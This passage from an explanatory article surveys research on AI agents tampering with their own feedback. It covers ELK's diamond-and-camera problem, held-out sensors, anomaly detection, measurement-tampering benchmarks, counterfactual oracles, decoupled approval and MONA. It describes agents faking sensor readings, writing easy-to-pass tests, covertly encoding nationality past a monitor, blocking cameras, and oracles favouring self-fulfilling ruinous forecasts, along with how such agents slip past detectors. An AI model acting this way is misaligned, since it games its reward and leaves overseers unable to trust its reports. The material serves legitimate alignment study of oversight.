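These rates come from the auditor's unconfirmed findings, and false alarms could account for a good part of them. If each clean iteration contained ten harmless edits and the auditor wrongly flagged each edit with a probability of 6.3 per cent, it would report tampering in 48 per cent of those iterations. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers designed their harmless edits to resemble tampering and most real edits would look less suspicious. The auditor also missed a quarter of the tampering.

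How long tampering edits persist may matter more than their exact rates. In HyperAgents and DGM, some tampering edits found in the first ten iterations were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100. Choosing the best-scoring version at each stage had evidently not removed them, and this method favours any edit that inflates the score. But Wang and colleagues' definition of tampering doesn't require an edit to benefit the new version, so the audit doesn't show how many of these edits raised a score and how many were careless changes that nobody had a reason to undo.

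## Can overseers learn what the sensors do not show?

An overseer who can't trust the sensors might still learn what happened from the agent's forward model. If the valve robot plans to hold a magnet to the flow sensor, its model has to take the magnet into account to predict a reading of 10 with the valve shut. The model therefore seems to represent that the reading will be false, although the predicted reading doesn't show it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines how people could get such facts out of a model. Researchers often call this problem ELK.

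### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its forward model takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage to come. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search program looks for the actions whose predicted footage this second model rates highest. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both produce the same footage, so they get the same rating.

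The proposed remedy is a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the forward model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. For example, they could let a weak AI system run the vault so any tampering is obvious. They would hope that the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger system does something they can't follow.

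Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the model's picture of the world into human terms. If the model records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator instead works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
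|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves an obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake image | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first three cases, with correct labels, neither reporter makes any errors, so the data don't favour the translator. But if undetected tampering leads people to mislabel 50 of 10,000 training cases, the translator's answers will differ from 50 labels and the simulator's from none, so training will favour the simulator. The search program could then gain by fooling people again.

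The Alignment Research Center wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so it rejected any proposal for which it could describe a plausible failure. Its 2022 competition drew 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that the center awarded 32 prizes but had a possible counterexample to each main family of proposals.

One prize-winning idea is that training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when almost nothing in the room has changed. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, and the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". But if the forward model stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters its record while greatly changing what the record describes, so a truthful reporter's answers would also jump and be penalised. This failure is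 possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

### Holding some sensors back

An overseer could also use sensors that the agent's model does not predict. Suppose the overseer of the valve robot attaches a microphone to the pipe. If the robot uses the magnet, the flow sensor reads 10 but the microphone records no running water. A person who has both readings can tell that something is wrong.

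The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses a version in which people see the held-out readings before they answer the training questions. Suppose the microphone reading lets them correct 45 of the 50 labels they would have got wrong. The answers of a reporter that simulates someone with only the flow reading now differ from those 45 labels, while the direct translator's answers differ only from the 5 that are still wrong. Training therefore favours the translator over this simulator.

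However, the Center's counterexample is a reporter that simulates someone with both readings, and so disagrees with neither. A model that represents the room well enough to predict the flow may need little extra calculation to predict the sound. It could detect the microphone, or infer from the overseer's past behaviour where one is likely to be. Even when it is uncertain whether a sensor exists, it can estimate what the sensor would record and what a person would conclude. The reporter gives better answers than before, but it is still wrong whenever tampering would fool every sensor.

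The overseer could instead train a model to predict any sensor's reading from its description, then use it to predict the readings of many sensors that nobody has installed. But the training data describes only real sensors, so predictions about imaginary ones could be meaningless. And if the agent looks for sensors and tampers with them, the correct prediction for any imaginary sensor it would have found is a forged reading.

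*some hacky elk ideas* proposes a simpler use of held-out sensors, with no reporter at all. The forward model predicts both the ordinary readings, o, and the held-out readings, h. The planner then chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(later o) | do(a), earlier o]

where u is the value of the ordinary readings. Since h does not appear in this formula, the planner gains nothing by faking the held-out readings. If faking the sound of water would take any effort away from faking the flow reading, the planner won't do it. Before the robot acts, the overseer compares the two predictions. A predicted flow of 10 with a silent pipe would reveal that the plan involves tampering.

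This avoids the human simulator, because nobody trains a model to imitate human answers. But a planner can accidentally produce a misleading reading on the held-out sensor. For example, the robot might pump water around a short loop that passes both sensors while the valve stays shut. Commenters on the proposal point out that this becomes more likely as the number of ordinary sensors grows, since one convincing fake scene may be easier to produce than many separate fake readings. A held-out sensor should therefore measure a different kind of thing from the ordinary sensors, since a second camera beside the first would add little. The argument also covers only tampering by the planner, and a thief who wants to fool the overseer has a strong reason to fake the held-out readings too.

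The check also loses value if engineers keep adjusting a system until it passes. Suppose that out of 100 designs, 50 are honest, 45 fool only the ordinary sensors and 5 fool the held-out sensors as well. A design that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being honest (50 out of 55). If the engineers retrain the 45 that fail until they fool the held-out sensors too, every design passes and the chance falls to 50 per cent. Starting again with a different approach after a failure would preserve more of the check's value.

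### Normal and abnormal causes of a good reading

A forward model may predict identical sensor readings for two plans but arrive at those predictions in different ways. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests using this difference to detect tampering. Researchers would first collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and find an explanation of how the model's calculations lead it to predict that the diamond will appear. For each new plan, they would check whether that explanation still applies.

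Normally, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a perfect copy between two frames, the footage doesn't change, but that explanation no longer holds. The overseer could then reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it might reject an unfamiliar plan that protects the diamond. The proposed method should accept such a plan if the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

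This requires a precise definition of an explanation, which the Center did not have, and an efficient way to tell the two causes apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates how the second requirement could fail with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test divides *a*ⁿ by *n*, where *a* is a whole number smaller than *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. With *a* = 2, the number 7 passes because 128 divided by 7 leaves 2, and 9 fails because 512 divided by 9 leaves 8. Every prime passes for every value of *a*, but so do some other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

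Suppose someone uses only the Fermat test to search for a prime above 3 that is divisible by 3. No such prime exists, so any number that passes is a false positive. A long enough search will find one, such as 561. Similarly, an agent that searches for plans with good predicted footage may find mostly tampering if real success is rare. If the model's calculations resemble the Fermat test, they may predict the footage correctly without containing anything that distinguishes real success from tampering.

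Mathematicians have better tests that exclude Carmichael numbers, and the author knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that nobody can tell apart efficiently. Even so, the author saw only about a 20 per cent chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart well enough to rule out sensor tampering. If they can't, rewarding honest answers won't help, because no efficient reporter could compute those answers. Studying the model's internals would face the same limit. The overseer might then have to rely on sensors that are so hard to fool that completing the task is easier.

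The Alignment Research Center has since turned mainly to other problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher there, describes this kind of anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner" and reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* was written by someone who worked at the Center for over a year and became sceptical of the whole programme.

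### Testing detectors on known tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) was the first experimental test of these ideas. It introduced four text datasets. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome that the detector doesn't see in training. The measurements always match the outcome in the trusted examples, but may not in the untrusted ones. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it is bad.

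| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "diamond" object in a list | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | Three methods beat the baselines but stayed far from perfect |
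| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Signs of each edit in the revised text | The best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | Test cases | No method beat the simplest baselines |

In one fake positive from the first dataset, some lines of code falsify the diamond's shine and description, and then the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. In a fake positive from the last dataset, a program that should add two numbers returns twice the first number, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

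Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, so it served as a forward model. Most of their detectors then used a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal activity. The most successful probe overall was trained to detect tampering by distinguishing trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagreed, such as those with the right shine but the wrong hardness. The researchers then applied it to examples where every measurement was positive. This works if the model's internal activity is similar for successful tampering and for failed tampering that left traces.

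Another probe learned to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives would look less familiar than real ones. A third probe removed the information about whether all the measurements were positive, then learned to predict the outcome from what remained. Another method, exclusion fine-tuning, left out some of the untrusted data when training the model's overall prediction. It did well on the diamonds but poorly on the stories.

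The text and function datasets contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, which may explain why the first probe did worse on them. The underlying models also predicted measurements less accurately on these datasets, and a detector can't extract an outcome that the model hasn't computed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.84 on the text dataset and 0.77 on the functions, compared with 0.97 on the diamonds and 0.92 on the stories.

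### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated the test on the diamonds and the stories, and the probe for evidence of tampering was still the best method. Its score is the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one. It scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the original study. The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly, because the method was the same and the gain probably came from details of how they trained the underlying model.

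Their own method, ACE, trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted examples but disagree on some of the untrusted ones. One should learn to predict the measurements and the other the true outcome. ACE came within 0.01 of the best score on the diamonds and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. It did this without using any untrusted measurements, so it might still work against an agent whose tampering never fails visibly. However, ACE has to assume how often the classifiers should disagree. The researchers assumed a rate of at least 10 per cent, which was close to the true rate of fake positives, but an overseer would not usually know that rate.

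Even a detector that scores 0.961 would miss about 20 per cent of the fakes if it rejected 5 per cent of the real positives, assuming its outputs for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width. With four honest plans for every tampering plan, about 5 per cent of the accepted plans would be fake. If a search produced 100 tampering plans for every honest one, that share would be about 95 per cent. The benchmark doesn't measure this danger, because its examples are fixed and no agent tried to evade the detectors.

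*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested anomaly detection more broadly. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They gave the detectors easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could identify use of the faulty rule on hard questions. One method averaged 0.94 across tasks with Mistral 7B but only 0.79 with Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked for every model and task. Detection also became harder on most tasks when the researchers used more names, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognising the names rather than the faulty reasoning.

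*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under several levels of oversight, labelled by quality, and then asks it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. According to the Center's prize results, a model trained under a similar proposal may treat a level of oversight that never occurred in training as a sign that something odd is happening, and behave unpredictably.

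Researchers have also had some success at recovering abilities that a model hides. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes work by Ryd and colleagues, who used a weaker model to supply training examples and rewards, and recovered almost all of the hidden performance of models made to underperform. But it notes that researchers had tested this and other elicitation techniques on models not built to resist them. As of late 2026, detectors can identify much of the tampering in simple datasets, but no published result here shows that they would catch a capable agent trying to avoid them.

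### What a truthful reporter could offer

A reliable direct translator would be most useful to an overseer with no feedback. Before the robot turned the valve, the overseer could ask whether water would flow, and reject any plan that only changed the reading. The overseer could also reward the robot according to the valve state that the translator reported. The translator would then supply the interpretation of the agent's beliefs that Everitt and colleagues' belief-based reward requires.

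The report would still be a prediction. A truthful reporter would repeat any error in the robot's model, so someone would need to inspect some of the valves.

The forward model may also never compute the fact that the overseer needs. As *some hacky elk ideas* points out, if the sensors would show the same thing whether or not a thief took the diamond, the model can predict their readings without computing whether the diamond was taken. The model might have enough information about the thief's tools and the vault's locks to determine the answer, but the overseer would need a way to make it do so.

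Finally, the overseer has to ask about the right things. An overseer who asks only whether the valve is open and the flow is real can get truthful answers and still not learn that the robot cracked the pipe farther along.

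## What happens when overseers withhold feedback on purpose?

An overseer who can't tell whether an agent has tampered with its feedback can try to remove the incentive to tamper. If a result never enters the agent's score, training gives the agent no reason to influence it. But the agent also has to learn something useful, so the overseer has to choose carefully which feedback to leave out.

### The counterfactual oracle

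An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can change the world. Suppose a company's profit will average 6 million dollars, with a variance of 4, if nobody publishes a forecast or if an oracle forecasts 6. If the oracle forecasts 0, investors pull out, the company collapses and the profit is exactly 0. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. Here both 6 and 0 are fixed points. If the oracle's score is minus the squared error, it scores −4 on average if it forecasts 6 and 0 if it forecasts 0, so it does best by making the forecast that causes the company to collapse.

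Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs. The system then hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic program waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The oracle's reward is

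R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the answer. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the best average score by giving the expected value of F. Minus the squared error is one such rule. Since only hidden answers can affect the reward, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer.

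The table gives the average scores for an erasure probability of 0.01.

| Forecast | Ordinary oracle, scored on published answers | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | 0.01 × −4 = −0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 × −(36 + 4) = −0.40 |

The counterfactual oracle does better by forecasting 6. The low erasure probability makes its scores small but doesn't change their order. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a diagram in which the actual state of the world doesn't affect the oracle's reward.

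The oracle must also have no influence over the erasures. In this example, any scored answer loses points on average and an unscored answer earns 0, so the oracle would gain by preventing erasures. If the designer added 100 points to the score of every erased answer, the oracle would gain by causing erasures.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where its forecast was hidden. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. With an erasure probability of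 0.01, it would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the design doesn't need a reward function. A system that predicts the next observation in a sequence can instead predict as though a message announcing an erasure has just arrived. Comparing its predictions with and without that message would show how much publishing a prediction could change the outcome. For the company above, the prediction would be 6 with the message and 10.5 without it.

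### Objections to the oracle

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that reading the counterfactual answer makes its premise false. The forecast of 6 would mislead someone who wanted to know the company's actual profit. The paper prefers answers that remain correct after people read them, but there are usually several, and it argues that choosing among them is itself an act. In the first example, an oracle that chose 0 over 6 would be choosing to ruin the company.

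For warnings, however, the counterfactual answer is often the useful one. If the oracle forecasts that a pump will fail in March unless somebody intervenes, engineers can replace the pump and prevent the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about questions on future risks. It also describes a variant that erases answers only in the oracle's planning model. People can then read every answer, but the quality of the answers depends on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads them.

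Hidden cases may also differ from ordinary ones in ways the designer didn't intend. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody still tests the treatment when the answer is erased. If doctors usually cancel the test when they get no answer, the oracle will learn to predict what happens after cancelled tests.

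Random selection prevents some of these differences. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes labelling a random subset of a system's cases, selecting each only after the system has made its decision. Any case could then become a training case, so the training cases keep up with changes in the questions. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* argues that this is the same idea as the counterfactual oracle. But random selection can't remove the effect of erasing an answer, because people who don't get one may act differently.

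Several oracles can undo the protection even if each one follows the rules. Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company that would earn 6, each has an independent erasure probability of 0.01, and people who can't see one forecast use the other. When the system hides the first forecast, people still read the second 99 per cent of the time. If both oracles give the same forecast o, it has to satisfy

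o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o)

which gives o ≈ 10.4, almost the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Rival firms with their own oracles would have to coordinate their erasures.

The design also assumes that the oracle gives no weight to later episodes. If the company that collapses after a forecast of 0 never recovers, an oracle that does give them weight may have a reason to cause the collapse. Forecasting 0 instead of 6 lowers its current score by 0.36 points on average. But people will read the forecast 99 per cent of the time, and the company will then collapse. Its later profits will be easy to predict, which raises the oracle's score by 0.04 points per question. An oracle that valued future scores as much as its current one would gain by ruining the company if it expected at least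 10 more questions about it. Shutting the oracle down after each answer doesn't remove this incentive if the oracle values its successors' scores.

Developers can also reintroduce the incentive by accident. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different remedy, competition between predictors, but notes that selection among models or economic competition can favour predictions that influence outcomes. If a firm tries several oracles and keeps the one whose published forecasts are most accurate, an oracle that forecasts 10.5 will beat one that forecasts 6.

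### Decoupled approval

The valve robot does more than answer questions. It acts, and its action can alter the feedback on that same action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy, π, which gives the probability of each action. The agent carries out one action, a, and asks a supervisor about the other, k. The supervisor's approval, δ(s, k), takes the long-term consequences of k into account. The agent receives d, which is the approval after any tampering, and updates the parameters θ of its policy by

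θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s)

where α sets the size of the update. A positive d makes k more likely. The agent therefore gets no feedback on the action it took, unless the two draws happen to match.

Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount to the approval of every query:

d = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

The added amount c can depend on the new state s′, and therefore on the action taken, but not on k. Under this assumption, the tampering provably cancels out of the average update, because a and k are independent.

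Suppose the supervisor gives an approval of 1 for turning the valve and 0 for using the magnet. The magnet adds 10 to whatever approval the robot receives, and the robot uses the magnet half the time.

| Action under evaluation | Average feedback if it is the action taken | Average decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the valve | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Use the magnet | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With decoupling, the magnet raises both averages by 5, so turning the valve keeps its advantage of 1.

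Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. For example, an action might raise approval only for queries about itself. If using the magnet added 10 only when the robot asked about the magnet, the magnet's average feedback would be 10 times the probability that the robot used it. Training would then favour the magnet if the robot already used it more than 10 per cent of the time, and turning the valve if it used the magnet less often.

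They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents its feedback, which the agent can change by pushing them. They counted an episode as tampering if the received feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table shows results for the policy-gradient version of their method and the main comparisons.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
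|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent was probably accidental. Decoupled approval reached the same level, but most of the improvement over ordinary learning came without decoupling. The approval agents learned only from the approval of a single action, so they had no reason to look for the blocks. Without decoupling, they still tampered with the blocks when they came across them. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time.

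The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. The experiment is therefore good evidence about incentives, but it doesn't show whether people could give equally good approval. Decoupling makes this harder, because they have to judge actions whose results they never see.

### Withholding later outcomes

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, leaves out everything that happens after the current step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose the action that maximises

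r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add up the rewards that follow.

Suppose fetching a magnet lowers the valve robot's reward by 0.1 now and raises each of its next five rewards by 1. Under ordinary training, fetching the magnet is worth 4.9. MONA doesn't count the later rewards, so if the overseer sees no use for a magnet and gives no approval, fetching it is worth −0.1, even if the overseer doesn't know that magnets fool the sensor. But the robot might also find that opening an unrelated vent makes the next five valves easier to turn. If the overseer can't see why that would help, opening the vent is also worth −0.1, and the robot won't learn a useful trick.

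Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It can still gain from a single action that earns an undeserved reward, or from misleading the overseer about its current action.

MONA and ordinary training were compared on two tasks with language models, using the same reward for each step. In the first task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, and its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA earned less of the visible reward but produced better programs.

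In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality rarely reacted. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

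The third test was a grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and earn twice the reward. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the original project's data, that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9 per cent.

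That MONA agent received ideal approval, computed from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced this with approval from trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low success rate may mostly reflect a lack of training, which may also explain why the agent didn't cheat.

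MONA's protection also depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used its result as the approval, and the model learned to pass nationality to the copy. At the extreme, an overseer who watches the whole episode and bases approval on the final reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

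The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder but that proved to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. In 2025 they thought the systems of the time didn't need the method, and intended it for agents whose cheating people could no longer detect.

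### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes withholding every consequence of a system's answers from its training. The predictor learns from a fixed collection of statements to estimate the probability that other statements are true. The collection distinguishes "someone claimed that the valve is open" from "the valve is open", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

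Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers are also not allowed to choose between versions based on how accurate their answers proved in use, which rules out the firm's contest between oracles. They can record what happened after an answer and add it to the data for a future predictor, but only as ordinary evidence.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Separate software selects which answers to release, using explicit rules that people can audit. For example, if forecasts of 6 and 0 would each come true once released, the software could choose the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. It also withholds any answer predicted to raise the risk of a specified harm by too much.

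The paper's main theorem concerns dangerous predictors. A predictor is dangerous if, even with these safeguards, releasing its answers would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training loss and shows that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, because it is a weighted average across the bands and no band can exceed C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

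The safety argument therefore depends on C and R being small, which the theorem doesn't prove. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

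Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If a single false belief about persuasion would produce all 10,000 errors, and one in 1,000 predictors in some band held it, R would be at least 0.001. They also argue that C is small because nothing in training points towards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but they acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

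The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents that other people build on top of the predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data. The paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts but no finished algorithm for doing so.

### What the agent can infer from silence

The four designs leave out different feedback, and each leaves the agent something it could still gain by influencing.

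| Design | Feedback left out of training | What could still be worth influencing |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Scores for answers that people read | The erasures and the scoring program |
| Decoupled approval | Approval of the action taken | Approval for queries that match the action |
| MONA | Outcomes after the current step | The overseer's opinion of the current step |
| Disinterested predictor | All effects of its released answers | Nothing that training directly rewards |

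The absence of feedback doesn't show how well the agent did in any of these designs, because the counterfactual oracle's erasures are random and the other designs leave out the same kind of feedback every time. In missing-data theory's terms, the agent can ignore the mechanism that removes the feedback. The valve robot's forward model may still predict that a magnet would raise later readings, but under MONA the robot gains nothing from them.

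Silence becomes informative when an overseer decides whether to comment after seeing what happened. Suppose the robot's turns work nine times in ten.

| When the operator comments | Probability that the turn worked, after silence |
|---|---|
| After a random tenth of turns | 0.90 |
| After 80% of failures and no successes | 0.98 |
| After half of successes and no failures | 0.82 |

An agent that assumes silence means approval can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose an honest turn scores 1 if the valve opens and 0 if it doesn't, averaging 0.9, while a turn that uses the magnet to fake the flow reading should score 0. One operator inspects the valve after a random tenth of turns and scores what they find. Another scores every turn from the flow reading but withholds the score when they notice the magnet, which they do in 90 per cent of the turns that use it. When they miss it, they give the turn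 a 1. The training program can either skip unscored turns or count them as approved by entering 1.

| How the operator withholds scores | What the program does with ⊥ | Average for an honest turn | Average for the magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Skips the turn | 0.90 | 0 |
| At random | Enters 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| After noticing a magnet | Skips the turn | 0.90 | 1 |
| After noticing a magnet | Enters 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

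With random withholding, imputing approval still favours honest turns, but it shrinks their advantage from 0.9 to 0.09, so the robot would learn to use the magnet if that saved effort worth 0.1. When the operator withholds scores out of suspicion, the robot learns to prefer the magnet whichever way the program handles ⊥. Skipping unscored turns removes every case in which the operator caught the robot and leaves those in which the magnet fooled the operator.

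The program could enter 0 for the turns with a visible magnet, which would lower the magnet's average to 0.1. But that is a penalty, not withheld feedback, and a robot that hid the magnet completely would still earn 1. Random inspections of the valve avoid this problem, because hiding the magnet doesn't change what the inspector finds.
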